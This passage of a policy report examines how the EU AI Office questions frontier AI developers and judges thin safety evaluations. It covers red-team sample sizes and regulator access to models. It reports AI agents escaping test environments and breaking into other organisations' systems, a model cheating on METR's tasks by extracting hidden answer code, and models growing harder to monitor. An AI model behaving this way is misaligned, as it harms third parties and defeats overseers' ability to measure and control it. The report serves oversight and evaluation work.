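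The companies have a point too. If applicants often misunderstand what a regulator expects, as the GAO heard, the regulator has probably explained it badly. The 152 days that a file spends with the company also aren't a fair measure of the company's slowness, because they might include time spent on a test that the FDA was right to require or a question that it didn't need to ask.

A regulator can find out how much of the delay it causes by recording where each second-round question came from. If the question arose from the developer's answer, as the one about split conversations did, the second round was necessary. If the reviewer could have asked it after reading the original file, the regulator caused the delay. A manager should check any question the reviewer could have asked earlier, and approve it only if the answer could change the decision. Such questions shouldn't be banned outright,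 because a reviewer who notices a serious danger late still has to ask about it.

### How many rounds can the AI Office afford?

The AI Office has few staff for this work, and sources differ on the number. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*, quotes a parliamentary reply by Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen that puts the total at more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. Most of the unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. The New Indian Express later put the total at around 125. The two figures may come from different dates or count different people. The New Indian Express also reports that the EU has already sent more than 30 requests for information, and that the lawmaker Brando Benifei considers the staffing nowhere near enough.

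The size of the safety unit matters more than the total headcount. If its 40 people spend half their time reviewing safety documents, the unit has 240 person-months a year for reviews. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months for one round on one danger. At that rate, a developer's report covering four dangers would take 16 person-months in the first round and 8 in a second round half as long, so the unit could review ten models a year. A third round of one person-month per danger would reduce that to eight or nine.

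These numbers are only a rough guide. The AI Office's staff might work faster than the DeepMind reviewers because they can request material that the reviewers had to reconstruct. But they also have to deal with incidents and updated reports, which may leave them much less than half their time for reviews.

The AI Office should plan for two written rounds and keep a third for problems that could lead it to restrict the model. If a serious disagreement remains after the second round, it could add a meeting, as the medicines agency does. A new incident or a major change to the model would justify restarting the rounds for the claims it affects, but a slow or empty answer would not, because a developer could then delay the decision by answering badly. After the last round, the AI Office should decide based on the evidence it has and count any unresolved issue against the claim.

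## What have AI developers been asked so far, and how did they answer?

Between August and December 2026, the EU's AI Office sent AI developers at least two rounds of questions. The first went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and safety. The second went to OpenAI and Anthropic, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies have replied, but the Commission does not appear to have published its letters or their answers. Most of what outsiders know comes from officials, journalists and a lawyer who represents developers. Their accounts give the subjects of the questions but not their exact wording.

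### The first letters

The AI Office sent its first letters on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents developers of general-purpose models, so he is closer to the letters than most commentators. Mondaq's commentary gives the date as 29 August, but the press had already reported the letters by then. On 26 August, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said in a Euractiv interview, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

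Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title was a poor choice, because the Act uses that term for voluntary requests about AI systems, whereas model developers have to answer. A developer that went by the title alone could have concluded that it didn't have to reply. Euractiv described an answer as compulsory, but added that the Commission could send a second request to a company that ignored the first, and that the company would then risk a fine. Article 101 does not make the fine depend on a second request.

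Nobody has published a list of recipients. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, an agency report from 6 October, names Anthropic and OpenAI among them. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, but none replied immediately.

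It is also unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Euractiv and Mondaq describe two sets of requests, one about copyright for more than 30 companies and one about safety for some developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which suggests a common questionnaire with an extra part for those developers. Either way, the safety questions probably went to far fewer than 30 companies.

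Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every developer because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. This gives developers a reason to talk to the AI Office early, but they probably risk less by being vague in a meeting than in a formal answer. The Act's fine for misleading information covers answers to a formal request. If the AI Office relies on something it learned in a dialogue, it should send the developer a short formal request to confirm it, as the NRC does.

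### The safety questions

In the Euractiv interview, Virkkunen described four topics:

- how developers protect their models and the buildings that house them, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
- how much access developers give to outside evaluators
- what developers do with safety recommendations from outside
- how developers monitor the use of a model after its release.

On 9 October Constantin told the Act's scientific panel that the requests covered three topics. She said the first was security, including whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. In a speech five days later, she said the other two were external evaluation and monitoring.

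The AI Office chose its topics well, because each one relates to a duty. Virkkunen made this connection herself in November. She told reporters in Lisbon that the Act requires developers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing and to monitor models on the market, according to ECO's Portuguese report *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

Her descriptions don't mention any claim that the AI Office doubted, or any particular gap in what a developer had sent. She told ECO that the AI Office had asked companies what they had in place. A developer can answer that with a policy document that is accurate and still leaves the regulator unable to judge whether the policy works. The letters may have been more precise than Virkkunen's summary, but if they were not, the AI Office could have got more from each topic by asking for facts it could check:

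| Topic | An easy answer to a general question | A more specific question |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | "We follow recognised security standards." | Who can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and what did the last attempted break-in by your own testers achieve? |
| Outside evaluators | "We work with leading experts." | Which version did each evaluator test, for how many days, and which safeguards did you switch off for them? |
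| Recommendations | "We take all feedback seriously." | What did each evaluator recommend for your latest model, what did you change, and why did you reject the rest? |
| Monitoring | "We monitor use at all times." | What share of use do you check, and how often do your checks miss misuse that your own staff have planted? |

The answer to the question about recommendations is probably the easiest to verify, because the AI Office can ask the evaluators for a list of what they recommended.

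A developer may not be free to decide who can test its model. Boursorama reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, needed months of negotiations before it could test Anthropic's Mythos model, which the US government had largely blocked from distribution abroad. A regulator should therefore ask how much access an evaluator got and, if access was refused, who refused it and why.

Under the cement ruling, general questions are easier to defend in a first letter, when the regulator knows little. But the AI Office knew more about some recipients than others. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code of Practice, as Punto Informatico notes, so they have to submit Model Reports. If the AI Office already had a developer's report, it could have quoted a claim from it. A general question made sense as a starting point for a developer that had sent nothing.

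### The copyright questions

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Many had published very little or nothing, according to Euractiv. The Commission wrote to developers that had not published the summary on the official form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Mondaq instead says the recipients had done neither, and that the Commission asked them for the missing summaries and for details of how they comply with EU copyright rules. One purpose was to help copyright holders find out whether developers had used their work.

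The part about the summary is the clearest request in the first round. The law requires the summary, copyright holders need it, and the developer has not published it. The AI Office can check whether the developer has answered by looking for the form online. The request is also easy to send to 30 companies because the letter hardly has to change.

The safety questions can't all be this simple, because most ask whether a measure works, not whether a document exists. Even the copyright request gets harder once the form is online. A developer could fill in the form by describing its training data as "publicly available web pages". The AI Office would then have to explain what the description lacked, which takes the same work as asking about a safety test.

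### From voluntary briefings to formal questions

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' intrusions before they told the public. On 31 July, officials said that both companies had briefed them and would send more information, and that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally" (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

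In October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent formal requests to both companies. According to Constantin, who summarises that report but could not confirm it independently, the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient before making the requests. Neither account explains what was wrong with the documents. If the AI Office told the companies only that their documents were insufficient, they would have had to guess what to add.

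Virkkunen then told ECO that on the previous Friday, 6 November, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic "specific questions, more questions" about the incidents. She said that the companies had already answered the first requests and that the AI Office was analysing their replies.

These accounts leave some doubt about the number of requests. OpenAI and Anthropic probably each received two, a general one in August and one about the incidents in November. Virkkunen, the most senior person to have described the requests publicly, described them as two separate steps. Her October speech listed the same topics as the August letters, so the October reports were probably about those letters too. Journalists had good reason to connect the letters with the intrusions, which had happened only weeks earlier.

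The main evidence against this is Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December. Its unnamed sources said the Commission had asked both companies about the intrusions in October. But the questions they described, about the details of the breaches and the effect on organisations in the EU, closely match the November questions, so the sources may have had the wrong month. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* also counts two requests to each company, though KultureGeek is a small outlet and relies partly on Bloomberg. The Commission may still have sent a separate letter in October, which would make three.

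| Date in 2026 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 July | OpenAI and Anthropic brief the Commission voluntarily | The Indian Express |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests | Mätzler |
| By 6 October | Several developers have complied, according to the Commission | Boursorama |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents | ECO |
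| 24 November | Both companies' replies arrive | KultureGeek only |
| 4 December | The Commission says it is assessing both companies' replies | Bloomberg |

### The questions about incidents

Virkkunen told ECO that the AI Office wanted to know how many incidents there were, which models were involved and which incidents happened in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a longer list that a Commission spokesperson gave to the news site Rapporteur. The AI Office also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, and asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

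These questions are better than the August ones. The gap is specific, because the AI Office had received reports of individual incidents but no overall picture. Virkkunen also gave ECO a good reason for asking. She said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She didn't name a claim to question, but an obvious one is that the companies had reported everything they should have.

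Her reason also shows the problem with asking only for a number. If a company doesn't always know what its agents do, it can report only the incidents it has found. Anthropic found its three cases by checking more than 140,000 test runs, and a company that checked 1,000 might have found none. The lower number would then reflect how much the company checked more than how its agents behaved. Companies might also define "incident" differently, with one counting every agent that reached the internet and another only those that did damage.

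Suppose a developer has reported two intrusions. A regulator could ask:

> In your incident reports of 3 August and 14 September, you state that these were the only two times your agents entered another organisation's systems without permission. You have not told us how you looked for others, so we cannot tell whether you missed any. We need to know this to assess whether you have met your duties to report serious incidents and to assess risks. Please list every occasion since 1 January when an agent connected to a system outside its test environment without your approval, whether or not it did any damage. For each one, give the date, the model and version, the country of the organisation affected, and how you found out. Please also tell us how many test runs you carried out in that period, how many you have searched, and how you searched them. Your answer will be complete if we can tell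 which runs you checked and what you found in them, even if the number of incidents is higher than you reported. If you cannot search all the runs in time, please search a random sample of a size we agree with you, and tell us when you will finish the rest. Please reply by 20 November, with a statement signed by the person who led the search. If you have not answered by then, we will treat the number of incidents as unknown and will not accept any claim in your Model Report that depends on your test environments being secure.

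The developer has to say how it found out about each incident because the answer is also evidence about its monitoring. If it learned of most of them from the victims, its own checks are poor, regardless of its policy.

The question about changes since the incidents is more open-ended. A company could answer with a long list of real improvements without saying whether they would have stopped the intrusions. To tie the question to a claim, the AI Office could ask whether the intrusions were among the circumstances that the Model Report says would undo the company's reasons for proceeding, and which statements in the report the company has changed since. If the company has changed nothing, it should explain why its reasons still hold.

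The question about monitoring is based on reports that new models are harder to monitor, but it is vague about what information is missing. A company could truthfully reply that the whole field is working on the problem. The company would have to be more specific if the AI Office asked for the results of the same monitoring test on the company's last three models, or for confirmation that it has never run such a test.

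### Who was asked, and when

The AI Office apparently sent the November questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic, although Virkkunen told ECO that other companies had also had incidents. According to Punto Informatico, she had mentioned Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators in her October remarks to the scientific panel. The AI Office may have good reasons for starting with the two companies whose cases were best known, but both had come forward themselves. If it questions only companies that do so, the others will learn to keep quiet. Asking every developer of a comparable model for the same count would be fairer and more informative.

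The timing is also open to criticism. The AI Office knew about the first intrusions by 31 July but did not ask how many there had been until 14 weeks later. It could have asked in its August letters, since the companies had already briefed it by then. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the companies' answers to the first round prompted the question, since the AI Office was still analysing those answers when it sent the second. In its defence, more cases had come to light by the autumn, and one count in November may have been more useful than an August count that was soon outdated. But the AI Office could have had both an early count and a current one by asking in August for a count and monthly updates.

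### The replies

Very little is known about what the companies said. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to detail what developers had supplied by early October, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Virkkunen complained in November that she had no overall picture, but by her own account nobody had asked the companies for one in August, so her complaint doesn't show that they had been evasive.

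If KultureGeek's date is right, OpenAI and Anthropic took at most 18 days to answer the November questions. That is quick for a full search of their test records, though they might have done much of the searching already. They could also have just counted the incidents they already knew about. The AI Office can tell which they did only if it asked how they had searched.

It also has to decide how much of the replies to believe. An open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which Uuk summarises, points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with its other powers where necessary, including evaluating models itself, fining developers and removing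 models from the market.

The AI Office already has a few ways to check developers' answers. Mätzler notes that the Office has launched a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It can also ask the victims of the intrusions. A list of affected organisations is easier to verify than a description of a company's safety culture, because each organisation has its own logs. If one has a record of an intrusion that the developer left out, the AI Office knows the answer is incomplete.

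Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. According to the sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, an argument that depends partly on whether the Act covers testing.

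Under that theory, the Commission would have to show that the original risk assessment was inadequate. It would need the version that existed before the tests began, including anything the company had written about the chance of an agent escaping. None of the public accounts mention this document. The reported questions are about how the companies have changed their risk assessments since the intrusions. The AI Office should ask for the earlier version with its date and edit history, or for written confirmation that the company never made one.

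## What can a regulator do when the evaluations are too thin to assess?

A developer can answer every question in full and still leave the regulator unable to judge its claim, because the evaluation behind the claim is too thin. An evaluation is thin when its size, design or reporting cannot support a judgement either way. The regulator can decline to begin the review, ask for more test runs, accept other evidence, run its own tests on the model, allow a narrower or temporary use, or record that it cannot assess the claim. The right choice depends on why the evaluation is thin and whether anyone can run a better one.

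### What makes a test thin

| Fault | Why the result settles little | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trials | A clean record could be luck | More runs |
| Weak elicitation | The model may be able to do more than the testers got out of it | A new attempt with better prompts and tools, and more time |
| No baseline | Nobody can say whether a score of 60% is high without scores for human experts or older models | The same test on people or on an older model |
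| Wrong version | The developer may have changed what the test measured | A repeat on the release version, or change records that show why the old result still applies |
| No threshold set in advance | The developer can call any result reassuring | An agreed threshold, then a new run on fresh questions |
| Result depends on scoring | Two reasonable scoring rules lead to opposite conclusions | Scores under each rule, or a repaired test |

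Some gaps are much easier to fix than others. A developer that kept its transcripts can rescore them in days. Adding a missing baseline takes longer because someone has to recruit the experts. A threshold is the hardest to add afterwards, since everyone has already seen the score and will be tempted to set the threshold so that the score gives the result they want.

A thin test may still be good enough if it finds danger. Weak elicitation usually makes a model look less capable than it is, so if a model crosses a danger threshold anyway, the regulator doesn't need a better test to know that it can. One success in the invented developer's 40 attempts would prove that there is a way past the safeguards, even though it would not disprove the 1% claim. A thin test becomes a problem when it finds nothing and the developer offers that result as evidence of safety.

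### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose the developer's answers settle most doubts about its red-team test by showing that the testers were skilled, their attacks varied, and the release version barely differs from the version they attacked. The number of attempts is still a problem.

If the safeguards let through a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

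*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all 40 attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 7.2%. If the true rate were any higher, 40 attempts would all fail less than one time in twenty. The regulator can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 7.2%, but the developer claimed less than 1%. Getting the bound below 1% would take 299 attempts without a success, and getting it below 0.1% would take 2,995. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bounds and is easier to calculate.

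If one attempt succeeds, the developer needs 473 attempts in total to support the same claim. It has to choose the number of attempts before it starts. Suppose it plans 299 attempts but extends the test to 473 if it sees exactly one success. If the true rate is exactly 1%, its chance of passing, with either no successes in 299 attempts or one in 473, is about 7.6%, not the 5% the regulator thought it was accepting.

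Even 299 is a minimum, because real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the testers try 23 attacks and word each one in 13 ways, which makes 299 attempts. If all the wordings of an attack succeed or fail together, the test has only 23 independent attempts and the bound is 12.2%. If the original 40 attempts were all rewordings of one attack, the bound would be 95%, and the reviewer would learn almost nothing from the test. When every attempt fails, the results are all the same, so the reviewer can't use them to calculate how closely the attempts were related and has to read the transcripts.

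The formula also assumes that attackers don't learn, but in practice they change failed requests and try again. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If that person publishes a method that works every time, the average success rate from earlier tests no longer predicts how often attacks will succeed. A regulator worried about determined attackers should also ask how long a skilled team takes to succeed for the first time.

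### When scoring decides the result

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do the task.

The model often cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

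| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

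There is a case for each treatment. Cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could do it without cheating, and a person who wanted to misuse the model might not care how it got the result. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder, so a few disputed attempts at long tasks can change the estimate a lot. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

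METR still reached a conclusion about the risk. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

That may well be right, but a regulator should be slower to rely on such evidence. The developer supplied the scores, and a trend is least useful for a model that departs from it, which is the model a regulator most needs to catch. METR warned the public not to treat its work as formal oversight, because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR also said it had changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review.

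A regulator in this position should ask for the result under every reasonable scoring rule. If the results all lead to the same decision, it doesn't need to choose between the rules. If they don't, the testers can repair the tasks so that the known cheats no longer work, then rerun them. They should give every model they compare the same instructions, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats.

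### Declining to begin the review

A regulator that controls when a review starts can return a weak file before spending months on it. The FDA and the NRC both do this, but they look for different things.

The FDA's *Refuse to Accept Policy for 510(k)s* (2022) gives staff 15 days to compare a medical device submission with a checklist. They check whether each item is present, and the policy expressly excludes the quality of the data from this check. The FDA made its checks more specific because it had been accepting many inadequate submissions, and staff then spent a lot of time writing long letters to ask for what was missing.

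The FDA's *510(k) Submission Process* explains that most companies now file through an electronic template and that the FDA screens each submission. If a submission is incomplete, the FDA puts it on hold, and the company has 180 days to send a complete replacement. An AI regulator could easily use a similar template that requires the model version, the number of attempts and the scoring rule.

The invented developer's file would pass a check of this kind because it contains a red-team report, but it would probably fail the NRC's. The NRC's *Acceptance Review Process for Early Site Permit, Design Certification, and Combined License* (2014) gives staff 60 days to judge whether an application for a new reactor is technically sufficient as well as complete. Among other things, staff ask whether the applicant has finished all the testing it needs, whether there are enough data for the staff's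 own modelling, and whether they could reach a decision in a reasonable number of rounds of questions, which the instruction suggests could mean two to four. The invented developer has not finished its testing, because nobody has attacked the release version.

In 2014 the NRC changed its test for accepting an application from whether staff had enough information to "begin" the review to whether they had enough to "conduct" it. Staff can now accept the application, reject it, or hold it for up to six months, without doing any technical review, while the applicant supplies specific missing material. The NRC released another instruction on acceptance reviews in 2021, so some of these details may have changed. Under the NRC's guidance on changes to existing licences, staff can still ask more questions after accepting an application.

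Declining to begin a review makes sense if a reviewer can spot the fault within days, the law allows the regulator to return the file, and the developer can't sell the product in the meantime. The AI Office can't count on the last condition. If it returned a Model Report unread, people would keep using the model and the Office would know less about it. It should start the review and ask for the missing test first.

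### Asking for more runs

If the developer could run a better test within weeks, the regulator should usually ask for one. In our hypothetical example, the developer's two employees made 40 attempts in a week, about two hours of work per attempt. At that pace, five people could make 299 attempts in three weeks.

A specification for the invented case might read:

> Please test the release version with its safeguards on, and do not change it during the test. Use at least 299 methods of attack that differ in substance, not only in wording, and include requests spread over several conversations. People from outside your company should choose and carry out at least half of them. Allow up to two hours for each method, and let the attackers read the model's responses and adapt. Count each method only once, and count it as a success if any version of it works. Count a partial answer as a success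 if it would help someone cause serious harm. Before you start, tell us how many methods you will test. Afterwards, please send us every result, including those from any attempts you stopped early.

Counting methods instead of messages mostly solves the problem of related attempts, and it lets attackers adapt without inflating the total. The specification sets no pass mark, so the regulator can still use a result that falls short. If one method in 299 worked, the upper bound would be about 1.6%, which would not support the claim but would be a much better basis for a limited release than 7.2%.

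If the testers can't think of 299 methods that really differ, they should report how many they found, and the developer would then have to make a weaker claim. Padding the list with rewordings would only hide the problem. Even a full set of 299 covers only the attacks that the testers could imagine, which is one reason to bring in outsiders.

### Accepting other evidence

Other evidence can replace a weak test if it bears on the same claim and doesn't share the test's faults. METR relied partly on such evidence when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. It had already found that small improvements on models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create a risk through automated AI research or through models copying themselves without permission. It then judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a small improvement of that kind, with no changes relevant to the risk in its design, its training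 incentives or what it could do in the world. The measured time horizon was uncertain, between 75 and 350 minutes, but METR did not need an exact figure to call the model low-risk.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one is a sensible way to save work on a minor update. But a developer can move far from the last fully tested model in small steps, each of which looks harmless compared with the one before. A regulator that accepts such comparisons should require developers to compare every new model with the last fully tested one, and should decide beforehand how large a difference requires a new full test.

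In the invented case, the developer might offer records from a public programme that pays outsiders to break the safeguards. If hundreds of skilled people had tried the release version for a month, those records could be stronger evidence than the 40 attempts. A letter from a respected expert who thinks the safeguards are strong would be much weaker evidence, because the expert would be relying on the same 40 attempts.

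### Testing the model directly

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The office can do this to check whether the developer complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, without having to show that its requests for information fell short.

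A numbered request with a closure criterion helps the AI Office show what it asked for and explain why the answer was not enough. The demand for access must give its purpose, set a time limit and state the fines for refusing. It must also give reasons, which Article 91 does not mention. Before demanding access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue about the developer's own tests and safeguards, which might make the evaluation unnecessary.

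The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 fills in the details. Under its Article 2, a decision that demands access must specify the technical means, the parts of the model and the conditions. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can go as far as anything the developer's own employees have, and the regulation lists several kinds:

| Kind of access | What the testers could find out in the invented case |
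|---|---|
| An API, the interface through which other software uses the model | Whether the safeguards stop new attacks |
| Internal access | How the model behaves with its safeguards off |
| Source code | Whether the filters really treat each conversation separately |
| The model's weights | Whether a little extra training would remove its refusals |
| The infrastructure that hosts the model | Whether the filters cover all traffic |
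| The system's state during a conversation, to inspect or modify | Whether the model or a filter stopped an attack |

For the 1% claim, the AI Office should start by testing the model through the API, since that is close to how attackers would use it. Copying the weights to a regulator's computers would create another place they could be stolen from and would add little to a test of the filters. Copying them would make more sense if the developer planned to publish the weights anyway.

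Two other provisions prevent a developer from technically complying while making the test useless. The access must be free of constraints that would seriously impede the evaluation, and the Commission may set a minimum speed and capacity. Otherwise, a developer could allow only one request a minute, and 40,000 automated attempts would take about four weeks. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record its tests, so that the developer can't train the model on the questions. It should do this carefully, because if the developer's safeguards use those logs to spot misuse, switching off the logging would also disable part of what the Commission is testing.

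The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. Article 4 lets it choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. Under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. The experts must declare their interests and protect confidential information. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

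The rule on contracts will affect some of the people best able to help. METR, for example, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. The Commission must consider such relationships, but the regulation doesn't say they disqualify an expert. The Commission would probably do better to appoint experienced testers and publish their past contracts than to insist on people who have never worked with a frontier developer.

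Before August 2026 the Commission could get access to a model only if the developer offered it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in the spring OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement about Mythos. At that point only the British AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly. The Commission can now demand access, but by 4 December it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information about their incidents, according to the spokesperson quoted by Bloomberg.

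Testing the model itself is worth the trouble when the claim is important and the developer can't or won't produce evidence that others can trust. It is also the only way to settle some questions. After its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that future models might get better at evading their developer's monitoring, and that nobody could check this in a normal pre-release test because it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. The regulation would let the Commission ask for this access, but the AI Office would need enough staff to use it.

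### Allowing a narrower or temporary use

A regulator can sometimes accept a thin test by limiting the release it has to justify. For example, the hypothetical developer might release its model for three months to 200 security researchers whose identities it has checked, while it runs the larger test. If the true success rate turns out to be 5%, far fewer people will have had the chance to exploit it than after a full release. The developer can also withdraw the researchers' access, which it could not do if it had published the weights.

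The limits have to match the danger. Restricting the number of users helps against misuse by strangers, but not against a model that breaks out of its test environment or thieves who copy it from the developer's servers. A few months without trouble among vetted researchers is also weak evidence about how the general public would use the model, because the people most likely to misuse it didn't have access.

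A temporary permission should end on a fixed date unless the developer delivers the test. If it continues until the regulator objects, the developer has little reason to hurry, and customers will soon depend on the product. Withdrawing the permission will then be harder for the regulator than refusing it would have been.

The AI Office does not license models, so it will often depend on the developer to offer such limits. The Commission can make a developer's commitments binding. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding (one that holds on a first look at the evidence) that the developer has broken the Act. A thin test doesn't establish the risk by itself,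 but it may support the finding, because a developer that released a highly capable model on the basis of 40 attempts has arguably neglected its duty to evaluate it.

### Recording "not assessable"

If no other choice settles the claim before the regulator has to decide, the record should say "not assessable". This means that the regulator has looked at the evidence and can't tell whether the claim is true. It is different from finding the model unsafe, and also from finding no sign of danger, though readers often confuse it with the latter. For the 1% claim, the entry might read:

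> We rate this claim as not assessable. The developer reports 40 failed attempts on an earlier version. Even if that version were identical to the release version, the success rate could be as high as about 7%. We have found no evidence that the rate is above 1%, but this is not evidence that it is below 1%. We could assess the claim if the developer tested the release version with at least 299 different methods. The developer expects to complete such a test by 30 June, and we will review this entry then.

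The entry needs the last two sentences. Without them, a reviewer could use "not assessable" to avoid a hard decision, and the developer would not know what to do next. If nobody knows of a test that would help, the reviewer should write that instead.

A safety case can't rely on a claim that the regulator is unable to assess. The effect on the release depends on how much of the case rested on that claim. If the developer also showed that the model contains no information dangerous enough to be worth extracting, the regulator might still accept the release. If the safeguards were the main reason to consider the model safe, the regulator would have to restrict or formally refuse the release, as far as the law allows.

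### Does asking for better tests amount to a ban?

Developers can object that a regulator who demands a test nobody can yet run has banned the product without admitting it. For some claims, nobody has a good test. METR considers its own time-horizon measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and some of the best models may already be past that point. No developer, however careful, could obey a law that required a precise time horizon for such a model.

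The objection that asking for more evidence amounts to a ban is weaker when the test exists and the developer just hasn't run it, since the work takes only three weeks for five people. OpenAI's hold on its largest training run in August shows that a company can wait for evidence while continuing smaller work.

Even when there is no good test, the developer usually has other options. It can make a smaller claim, as the bone cement company did, remove the tools that make an ability dangerous, or limit who may use the model. The regulator should leave these options open by asking for enough evidence to judge the claim instead of insisting on a particular test. If no developer could release a model without a test, developers would have a strong reason to pay for inventing one.

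These replies fail if the regulator can't describe any evidence that would satisfy it. In that case, it has in effect banned the product and should say so. There may be good reasons to ban a product that nobody knows how to assess, but legislators should make that decision openly, and a court should be able to review it. Sending the developer one request after another would hide the decision and waste everyone's time.

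Strict tests can also fail a developer whose safeguards are better than it claims, a problem regulators tend to overlook. Suppose the invented developer's safeguards are twice as good as it claims and let through only 0.5% of attempts. If the regulator insisted on 299 attempts without a success, the developer would have only about a 22% chance of passing. A larger test would be fairer. With 1,000 attempts, the regulator could allow four successes and keep the same level of confidence, and the developer's chance of passing would double to about 44%. But a larger test costs more, and a small company may not be able to afford it.

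The developer should bear any remaining uncertainty that it could remove by doing more work. It has the model, the records and the profits, while the public can't run the missing tests and usually doesn't know they are missing. If the public bore this risk, the developer with the weakest tests would get to market first.

It is harder to say who should bear the uncertainty when nobody can remove it. The developer can't shorten the delay by working harder, and waiting hurts people who would have benefited from the model, including those who would have used it to find security holes before criminals did. The decision should depend on the worst plausible outcome. If the harm would be limited and the developer could reverse the release, the public can reasonably bear some of the risk temporarily, provided that someone is monitoring for problems. If the harm could be mass casualties, or if the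 developer can't withdraw the model, the developer should have to wait. The EU allows release before review, so the public there bears much of the risk by default.

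## What if the information is secret, or does not exist?

A developer may leave a question unanswered because it does not want to share the information, is not allowed to, or does not have it. Its reply can look the same in all three cases. Suppose the regulator asks the invented developer for the session logs of its two red-team testers, and the developer replies that it is "unable to provide" the second tester's logs. The developer may fear that the logs would leak and teach outsiders how to attack the model, the tester may have used a security contractor's tools under a contract that forbids disclosure, or nobody may have saved the logs.

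### Finding out which it is

The regulator should first ask whether the logs exist and, if they do, exactly what stops the developer from sending them. It can also ask for each file's name, date and length. These details reveal little, and they make it harder for a developer to claim secrecy when it never did the work.

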